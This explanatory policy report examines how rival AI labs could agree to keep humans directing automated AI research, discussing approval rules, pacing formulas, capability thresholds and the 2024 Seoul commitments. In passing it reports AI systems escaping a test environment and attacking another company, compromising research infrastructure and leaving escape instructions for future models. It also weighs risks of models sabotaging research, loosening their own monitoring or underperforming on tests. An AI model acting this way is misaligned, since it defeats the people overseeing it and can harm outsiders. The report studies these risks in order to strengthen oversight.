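# Industry agreements to keep humans in charge of AI research

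## Why a lab would want its rivals bound too

Under an industry agreement to keep humans in charge of AI research, competing AI companies would all accept the same limit on how far they let AI systems run their research. The companies that matter most here are frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general AI models.

Much of a frontier lab's work is research on its own models. This involves proposing changes to how a model learns, writing code to test them at small scale, and reading the results to decide which changes to include in the next large training run. A few years ago people did all of this, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of this work.

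Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people directing each step. The idea goes back at least to 1965. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts I. J. Good's argument from that year that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now treats this as a near-term possibility for his company's model. He wrote that each new version of Claude "could be built by the version before it", as quoted in Axios's *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

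Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Clark and Marina Favaro, sets out the main worry. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend. If models build their successors, those faults could grow more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control. Human direction is meant to guard against this by having people choose the research questions, approve the consequential steps and judge the results, even where AI does the work in between.

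### Three grades of automation

"Automated research" can mean very different things. In assisted research, people do the work and use AI as a tool, as when a researcher writes an experiment and asks a chatbot for a few lines of code. In human-directed research, people set the question and judge the answer, and AI systems do the work in between. In AI-directed research, the AI system also decides what to investigate and which results to build on.

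An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much AI can do while people still direct the research. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

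In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI says its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would also work under human supervision, although the name suggests AI-directed research. Clark went further in May 2026, putting the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Lermen (2026) cites this forecast but reminds readers that such statements come from commercial labs.

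### Where the labs stood in late 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the execution at Anthropic and OpenAI, and people were still doing most of the directing.

Claude's contribution to AI research is easiest to measure in code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a small training program, and the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

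Deciding what to try next is closer to directing research, and Anthropic has tried to measure that as well. Its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions from January to March 2026 when the researcher had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

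The 64% figure comes only from moments when the researcher made some kind of mistake, so it is easy to read too much into it. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A lab that always followed the model would therefore fix some bad decisions but spoil many good ones, because it could not tell beforehand whether the researcher's decision was a good one.

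OpenAI instead measures whether agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) finish the tasks researchers give them. Its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published on November 18, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months. Some of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Estimated success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves a finished model to users, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates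 Vary by Task* (2026).

High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in the data to August, according to the company's September report. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticised the agents' judgment. They said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a small sign that agents are contributing more to ideas, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage there.

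By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on ratings by Claude. Humans can therefore still direct research that Claude leads. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Under the index's definition, people could still be choosing the research questions at that point.

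The best outside evidence on whether AI is making the models improve faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot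 check part of the conclusion.

### Four premises

A lab that worries about losing control of its research could simply keep its people in charge. The argument for an agreement starts from the reasons why it may not:

1. Human direction may slow a lab down.
2. Speed matters commercially.
3. No lab can rely on the others' restraint.
4. So each lab automates, even if all of them would prefer otherwise.

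The claim that human direction slows a lab is the most disputed of the four. In its favour, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became. As AI improves, the human steps therefore look increasingly worth cutting.

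But the automated steps may be worth running only because humans direct them, and that arithmetic counts the human steps purely as delay. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, calls agents' poor performance on open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck, though it leaves open whether recursive self-improvement depends on solving it. If agents choose experiments badly, a lab that let them choose would waste computing power, and human direction would do it no harm and might help. At a workshop that the Georgetown research centre CSET hosted in July 2025, experts were already split between those who expected full automation and those who saw an ordinary extension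 of existing software tools.

Measurements have not settled the matter. In a July note, METR (2026) observed that most benchmarks of AI research either report no human baseline or cover only a single length of time, and that their problems often do not resemble frontier work. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be better but is very hard to run accurately.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work backwards from METR's result instead. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on the amount of computing used to train it, multiplied by how efficiently the lab's methods use that computing. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress by improving methods alone, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers'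 labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speedup in labour is the square of the speedup in methods, so four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, and calls the figure very uncertain. A lab that kept people in charge would risk losing some of that speedup. The same model implies that its progress would fall by a smaller proportion than its labour, because experiments also need computing.

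The evidence that speed has commercial value is indirect. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it sees that information as a competitive advantage. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic passage on "compute multipliers", improvements in method that let a lab get more out of the same chips. According to the passage, these improvements stack, and Anthropic expects Claude eventually to discover them by itself. A lab that found them sooner would have cheaper or better models to sell. It is unclear how long such a lead would last or how much revenue it would bring, and labs have reasons to exaggerate their own acceleration. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's account of its acceleration.

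The claim that labs cannot rely on one another is easier to defend. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, as Anthropic puts it. A lab that continues while the others pause could also take the lead. Labs do sometimes hold back alone. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total activity barely fell. Rivals know about the episode because OpenAI chose to publish it, and they could hardly have based their plans on it.

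Public statements from people at the labs give some evidence that labs would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules on the same September weekend that OpenAI published its account of AI speeding up its research, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. But the labs also have reasons to automate besides competition. OpenAI, for example, hopes that an automated researcher will help solve the safety problems themselves. The public statements therefore support slowing down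 together more than they support not automating, and how much a lab would give up for a joint slowdown depends on payoffs that the statements don't reveal.

If the premises hold even roughly, a lab that keeps people in charge of its AI research when its rivals don't will slow only itself down, and may achieve nothing except letting a less careful lab take the lead. It would lose much less ground if its rivals accepted the same duty.

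### What a lab can promise

The ways a lab can take on a duty differ in who else must accept it and who can enforce it. A pledge is a public promise by one firm, or the same promise by several, that no other firm can enforce. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot safeguard sufficiently. Such a pledge leaves competitors free to carry on.

A conditional commitment is a promise to accept a limit if named others verifiably accept it too. Anthropic has come close to making one. It wrote that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it didn't name those developers.

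In a pact, several labs accept the same duty towards one another, so each has standing to complain if another breaks it. For example, a hypothetical contract could require Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each to have a named employee approve every large training run, with an arbitrator to hear disputes between them.

A legal mandate applies to every lab in a government's jurisdiction, whether or not the lab agrees to it. OpenAI has asked for a modest one that would require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Labs would have to disclose how much of their research they had automated, but the law would not stop them from automating the rest.

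## Writing a rule for human direction that can be checked

The labs' usual wording about human direction is too loose to enforce, whether it appears in a law, a contract or a public promise. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" among the company's goals. An employee who read a weekly summary of what the AI agents had done would arguably be part of that loop. A rule that outsiders can check has to name an act that someone must perform, and the act has to leave a record that they can compare with what the lab did.

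The rule also has to target human direction, which is easy to confuse with slower research. Fist and colleagues write that automated research could add to the danger by bringing risks forward and by reducing human oversight of the work. Limiting speed helps with the first problem, and preserving human direction helps with the second. A lab can do either without the other. It could run half as many experiments as last year and let an AI system choose all of them, or it could have its scientists choose every research question and still move faster than it does today.

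OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, mostly concerns capability, despite its title. It calls on labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Even if OpenAI filled those gaps, a lab could stay under the limit and still let its models choose all of its research. The limits would support human direction only indirectly. OpenAI wants the first one to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and slower progress would give people more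 time to monitor them but wouldn't require them to do so.

### Approving decisions

The most direct rule requires named people to approve certain decisions before the lab acts on them. These should include research agendas, because they settle what the agents work towards, and large training runs, because they turn research results into a new model. They should also include changes to safeguards (the monitoring, access limits and sealed-off test environments that contain the agents), because without safeguards people may never find out that something has gone wrong.

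The record of each decision would be a dated document stating what the agents proposed, what evidence the approver read, and what the approver decided and why. Labs have started to produce something like this for training runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about how risky an activity is. Even a rougher document would commit its signer to claims that others could later show to be false.

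An auditor would also need to know about decisions that nobody submitted for approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI systems would search central logs of all critical AI development for problems. If every signatory kept such logs, an auditor could compare them with the approvals and find any training run that lacked one.

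A rule that a person must sign off on every experiment becomes weaker as the number of experiments grows. A hypothetical lab with 20 reviewers working eight-hour days has 9,600 minutes of review time a day, assuming no one takes a break. If AI systems run 1,000 experiments a day, each gets 9.6 minutes of review, which might be enough to read a short plan but not to check the code behind it. At 10,000 experiments a day, each gets 58 seconds. A count of signatures would show perfect compliance in both cases. To restore the 9.6 minutes, the lab would have to hire another 180 reviewers or run fewer experiments, and if it ran fewer, the rule would mainly be limiting the pace of research.

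Now suppose the rule names decisions instead. In the same invented lab, the 10,000 daily experiments serve 40 research questions, which people review every week. In a typical week the lab also starts six large training runs and makes ten changes to its safeguards. That makes 56 decisions a week, and the 20 reviewers have 800 working hours between them, or about 14 hours per decision. The agents could double the number of experiments under each question without reducing that time.

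A lab could still comply in form only, by having people approve decisions that are too broad. Approval for "making training more efficient" would cover almost anything. Each approval should state a question, a computing budget, an expiry date and the kinds of result that must go back to a person before the agents continue. If the rule defines a large training run as one above a certain amount of computing, a lab could avoid it by splitting one run into ten smaller ones, so the rule should add related runs together.

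It also matters what happens when nobody decides. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an arrangement that a pact could copy. If the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under an approval rule built the same way, a proposal that no one had time to read would not go ahead. If silence counted as consent, overloaded reviewers would approve proposals they hadn't read. Good records also cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the work it monitors.

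An approval rule secures human direction if the approver has enough time and knowledge to judge the proposal and enough authority to refuse it. The record can show how long the approver had, but it is much less reliable for telling whether they would have lost their job for refusing.

### Slowing research by formula

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, took a different approach in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper sets out several options for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. The group wrote with US government enforcement in mind but thought coordination between companies might be enough for some options. It would begin, if necessary, with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, then move to a rule that lets training resume.

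One such rule would set a minimum age for the models used in AI research. The group's best guess is nine months from the end of training, so in December 2026 labs could use only models finished by early March for this work. The record would consist of each model's completion date and logs of which model did which work. Dates are easier to check than capabilities, but auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The group thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

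A lab might get around the age rule by continuing to train an old model under its old name, so a model's age should be counted from its most recent training. The lab might also have its newest model write a research plan during a "product test" and then have an older model carry it out. Auditors could catch this only if they also saw the product-testing logs.

The age rule has some advantages. It delays the point at which a model capable of sabotaging research, or of shaping its successor to its own ends, could do so. The public would probably also use each model before the lab used it for research, so outsiders would have months to discover its faults. If progress is slow, a lab would lose little by following the rule, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. A lab that doubts recursive self-improvement is coming should therefore find the rule fairly easy to accept.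 But the rule limits how capable the AI researcher is and does not require people to direct it, so the nine-month-old model could choose every experiment.

The group's alternative is to control how labs use their computing. For example, at least 70% might go to running finished models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group's forecasts assume that the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as another 5% of the computing would, so the effective share is nearer 10%. Auditors would compare each lab's computing accounts with the jobs its machines ran, and anyone could check whether the safety research had been published.

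A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work is both. Requiring labs to publish everything they do with the safety share would help, because a lab has little reason to use that share for capability research if its rivals will benefit from work it funded. However, labs may avoid running safety experiments on their best code for fear of revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to frontier models. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, allowing exceptions for code that would expose a model's design, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

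A lab could get around the 70% share by selling computing to a friendly outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. Each job would look like customer business. The group would therefore bar labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Even if every lab obeyed, the rule would slow research down without keeping humans in charge of it, because AI systems could still plan and run everything in the remaining 5%. A lab with so little computing to spare might be more tempted to let them if it thought they would waste less of it than people would.

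In principle, the group most favours a ceiling on assessed risk. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to catastrophe. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, and the company would have to keep that average below a limit, perhaps 1% a month.

That figure comes from a hypothetical example. The group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, it arrives at an average of roughly 1% per company per month. This is roughly right if the dangerous period lasts 18 months, as the example assumes it would at full speed. If three companies each run an independent 1% risk every month for that long, the chance of at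 least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. If slower progress stretches the period to two years, the chance rises to about 52%, so a longer period would require a lower monthly ceiling. The group admits that 1% is enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk ceiling is the only one of these formulas that could give a lab credit for human direction. If a lab gave a named person the power to withdraw a misbehaving model, the assessors could lower their risk estimate. But they could also lower it for safeguards that involve no people, and a lab might one day persuade them that human approval adds nothing.

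A lab that wanted to comply in form only would also rely on persuasion. The record would consist of the assessors' reports and supporting evidence, but nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The group expects companies to press assessors for low estimates and warns that bias would be hard to prove. This would be especially awkward in a pact, because a rival can show that a training run lacked an approval but would struggle to show that a 0.9% risk was really 1.1%.

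### Limits that begin at a threshold

All of the rules so far could apply from the day the labs sign. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, propose an "if-then" version of pacing. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would take effect only when a lab passed a threshold, and would move computing power and skilled staff from the risky work to either diffusion (running existing models for customers and building new uses for them) or research on making automation safer and society more resilient.

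This version is less demanding for labs today, since they give up nothing unless the risk appears. Even then, their AI might improve much faster than it does now. The proposal leaves the thresholds to be set later and recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines on managing the risks.

A pact based on this proposal would need two records, one of the measurement and one of where computing and staff went before and after. A lab could easily manipulate the second, because a coding agent is both a product and the tool that automates the lab's research. The lab could move the team that builds the agent from "research" to "applications" without changing anyone's work. Whether the proposal protects human direction depends on the activities it lists. A threshold for "agents choosing training experiments without a person's approval" would protect it directly,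 while a threshold for the rate of progress would only limit speed.

The labs have already set some thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A pact could use one of these thresholds as its trigger, the event or measurement that puts its limits into force.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning that capabilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. For example, if a lab normally triples both the computing it uses and the efficiency of its methods each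 year, a ninefold gain overall, doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

These definitions are precise, but they would be hard to apply in a pact. METR's October estimate put Anthropic's rate of improvement just under double the historical rate, with a confidence interval that includes doubling. The estimate also covered only clearly defined tasks, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities. Anthropic and a rival could therefore accept the same data and disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out the threshold then in force was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It clarified the wording in April and revised it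 again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help.

Crossing the threshold also does little to keep people in charge. Anthropic's plans for that stage include stronger security, the central logs, tests of its models' behaviour and published risk reports with outside review, but none of these reserves a research decision for a person. Crossing the threshold would not in itself oblige Anthropic to stop either, because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped the original version's unconditional commitment to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

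Another part of the policy comes closer by requiring risk reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This requirement depends on how the lab uses a model, regardless of the model's measured ability. A pact could impose limits under the same condition, starting when a lab lets AI systems run research at scale with nobody directing them.

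OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which OpenAI said in August 2026 it would revise, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level, which triggers tighter security, if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. This could be shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

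At four weeks per generation, a lab that waited three months to confirm the pace would already be about three generations further on. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside evaluators had tested the company's GPT-5.5 model for biological and cyber risks, but according to the critique none had assessed self-improvement. The critique proposes that a lab should halt when an independent body determines that METR's time horizon for its models has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It is easier to measure than "superhuman", but an auditor still couldn't use it to determine whether people are directing the work.

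OpenAI's experience with its cybersecurity threshold shows why it matters that the company judges itself. In July 2026 one of its models escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a different model, Astra, was the company's first to reach Critical for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The framework prescribes the same halt for this threshold as for self-improvement, and both halts last only until OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers adequate.

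In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a level for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. One company's threshold therefore referred to its entire research staff, another's to a superhuman scientist or progress in a fifth of the time, and Google DeepMind's to any one team. If each signatory used its own framework, the same pact could bind one lab months before another. The signatories would need a single threshold and an outside party to judge whether a model had reached it.

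They would also have to guard against labs making their models look weaker than they are. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on AI research tasks, to see what it can really do, and by searching the lab's work for signs that the lab trained it to underperform.

Even a perfect threshold would determine only when a duty begins. A lab could let agents set its agenda while far below all of these levels, or still have people choosing the questions while far above them. The duty therefore needs its own wording, and an approval rule is the best candidate.

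### Four hard cases

Suppose that an AI system proposes every research question and a person always accepts. The age and computing rules don't cover this case, and it would fully comply with an approval rule. A 100% acceptance rate should arouse suspicion, because Anthropic's tests on past research sessions suggest that a person who accepted everything would lose many good decisions. But it doesn't prove that the approver has stopped thinking, since the system may have discarded its worst ideas first.

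An auditor could test the approver by slipping flawed proposals into the queue and counting how many get through. Airport security services test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures. For a sample of decisions, the approver could also write down a preferred option before seeing the AI's. If the two often differed and the AI's was always chosen, the approver would probably not be directing much.

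AI review of AI-written code is harder to judge, because banning it could make research less safe. Anthropic's human reviewers already can't keep up with Claude's output, and a machine may spot errors that a tired person would miss. But two models from the same lab may miss the same errors, and they might even cooperate with each other. Fist and colleagues cite a report that an OpenAI model left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment, although it was still unclear where the notes were and what they said.

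A reasonable rule would let AI systems review ordinary code and require a named person to approve any change to the safeguards or to the scoring that shapes the next model. The person could use AI to understand the change, but would have to be able to explain it to an auditor without help. If reviewing research code counts as assisting research, the nine-month rule requires the lab to use an older and probably weaker reviewer, which is one reason to make an exception for monitoring.

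A lab could also move the work to a contractor. The pact should therefore cover research done with a signatory's models, chips or money, whoever employs the researchers. Requiring approval for training runs gives some protection, because the results of outside research usually have to enter a run at the lab before they improve its models. That protection fails if the contractor trains the whole model and the lab only licenses it. The pact would therefore have to bar signatories from releasing any model whose developer had not kept the same approval records. It should exclude independent academic work, because labs would otherwise become responsible for every paper they read.

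Finally, safety research can make models more capable. A better method for getting a model to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and more useful to customers. Under the publication rule, the lab could do this work but would have to share the results. Under an approval rule, the approver could record both expected effects. This overlap becomes a problem if the pact exempts safety research altogether, because the exemption would also cover work that makes models more capable.

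### Whether to exempt safety research

The main argument for exempting safety research is that the slowdown is meant to give it time to catch up, so it makes little sense to slow it as much as other AI research. Strong AI systems may also be very good at safety research, as they were in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. Nine-month-old models might have done considerably worse. Safeguards also depend on capable models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and when it restricted research on Astra in August, it gave priority to restarting safety and alignment work. A limit that weakened the models a lab uses for defense, along with the models they defend against, could leave the lab worse off.

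However, a lab could describe much of its ordinary research as safety research, often sincerely. An exemption broad enough to cover everything useful would also allow much of the lab's capability research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its age rule, but would drop the exemptions if they became too complicated or too easy to game.

Safety research may also warrant more human direction than other research, because a model with hidden goals could do a lot of damage by writing the tests for its successor or finding reasons to loosen its own monitoring. If people stopped directing safety research before other research, they would be giving up control of the work they rely on to judge whether they can trust the rest.

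The argument for exempting safety research is about speed and the use of strong models, while the worry about hidden goals is about who decides. A pact could therefore exempt safety research from limits on computing or model age but still require people to approve its questions and any change to safeguards. This would add little delay, since the agents could run any number of experiments under an approved question. To discourage labs from relabelling other work as safety research, those using the exemption would have to publish their results. Some results could help attackers or expose trade secrets, so researchers would need a way to request redactions. The AI Futures Project would let outside auditors with full access to the records decide these requests case by case, with instructions to ensure that any capability gains still reach the public.

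## The 2024 Seoul commitments and how firms have kept them

Rival labs have agreed to common wording on safety at least once. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are a pledge that no signatory can enforce against another. The companies' record since then gives some idea of how labs might treat a common rule on human direction of AI research.

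### What the companies promised

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China, which now calls itself Z.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that Magic and NVIDIA of the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax of China had joined by February 2025. This brought the total to 20, the number the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports.

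The full text, also archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The outcomes are that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

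Most of the substance of the Seoul commitments is in the first four paragraphs. Each company promises to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

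Suppose a lab sets its threshold at the ability to help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous pathogen. The lab's tests suggest that its new model can do this, so it adds filters that block such requests and estimates the remaining risk. If the estimate is low enough, the lab may release the model. Otherwise it has to improve the filters or stop. The lab chooses the threshold, runs the tests and makes the estimate. It is supposed to take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto.

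Two other provisions loosen the promise. Because the science is still developing, the companies may change their approaches to the three outcomes, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, though they should still share more detail privately with trusted actors.

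The commitments allow a company's approach to the outcomes to evolve, but it is less clear that they allow the outcomes themselves to change. A company could plainly replace one test with a better one. Dropping the promise to halt would be harder to justify, because that promise is part of the agreed text. The commitments don't name anyone to decide such questions.

### Whether they cover research inside a lab

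The commitments don't mention AI systems doing AI research, which is unsurprising for 2024. Anthropic recalls that when it wrote its first safety framework in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and they could not yet run long experiments for a lab.

Some clauses could still apply to automated AI research. Companies must consider the context in which they develop a model as well as the context in which they deploy it. If agents choose the experiments that shape a new model, that is surely part of its development context, and a careful risk assessment should cover it. The best practices in the text include safeguards against "insider threat", which a lab could apply to an AI agent with access to unreleased models. A company can also set a threshold for automated AI research, as several have.

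The Seoul text is unclear on whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it, so each company can choose. If it does count, a lab should assess a new model before letting it work on the lab's own research. If deployment means only release to customers, the lab might not have to assess the model until months after the model has started helping to build its successor. Anthropic's current policy uses the broader meaning, and its risk reports have to cover some models that it has deployed only internally.

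None of these clauses requires humans to direct AI research. The companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping their commitments, which implies that somebody is in charge of the safety framework. They didn't promise that a person would choose the research questions or approve a training run. A lab could hand its whole research agenda to AI systems and still comply with all eight paragraphs if it judged the remaining risk to be below a threshold it had set itself.

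### Who published a framework

By the February 2025 deadline, ten of the original 16 companies had published a safety framework or a draft of one. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing comparable. Of the four later signatories, Magic and NVIDIA had frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax did not. The total is 12 of 20 if xAI is included, though xAI called its document a draft and did not finish it until August 2025.

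Publishing a document did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that month that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept it. Those it named included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

The number of frameworks then seems to have stopped growing. In a March 2026 analysis, GovAI counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic, the same number as a year earlier. The companies that met the deadline included the leading American labs, so the missing frameworks mattered less for the most capable models than one might infer from 12 out of 20. The gaps are a bigger problem for a pact that would need to include Chinese labs, because none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework on time.

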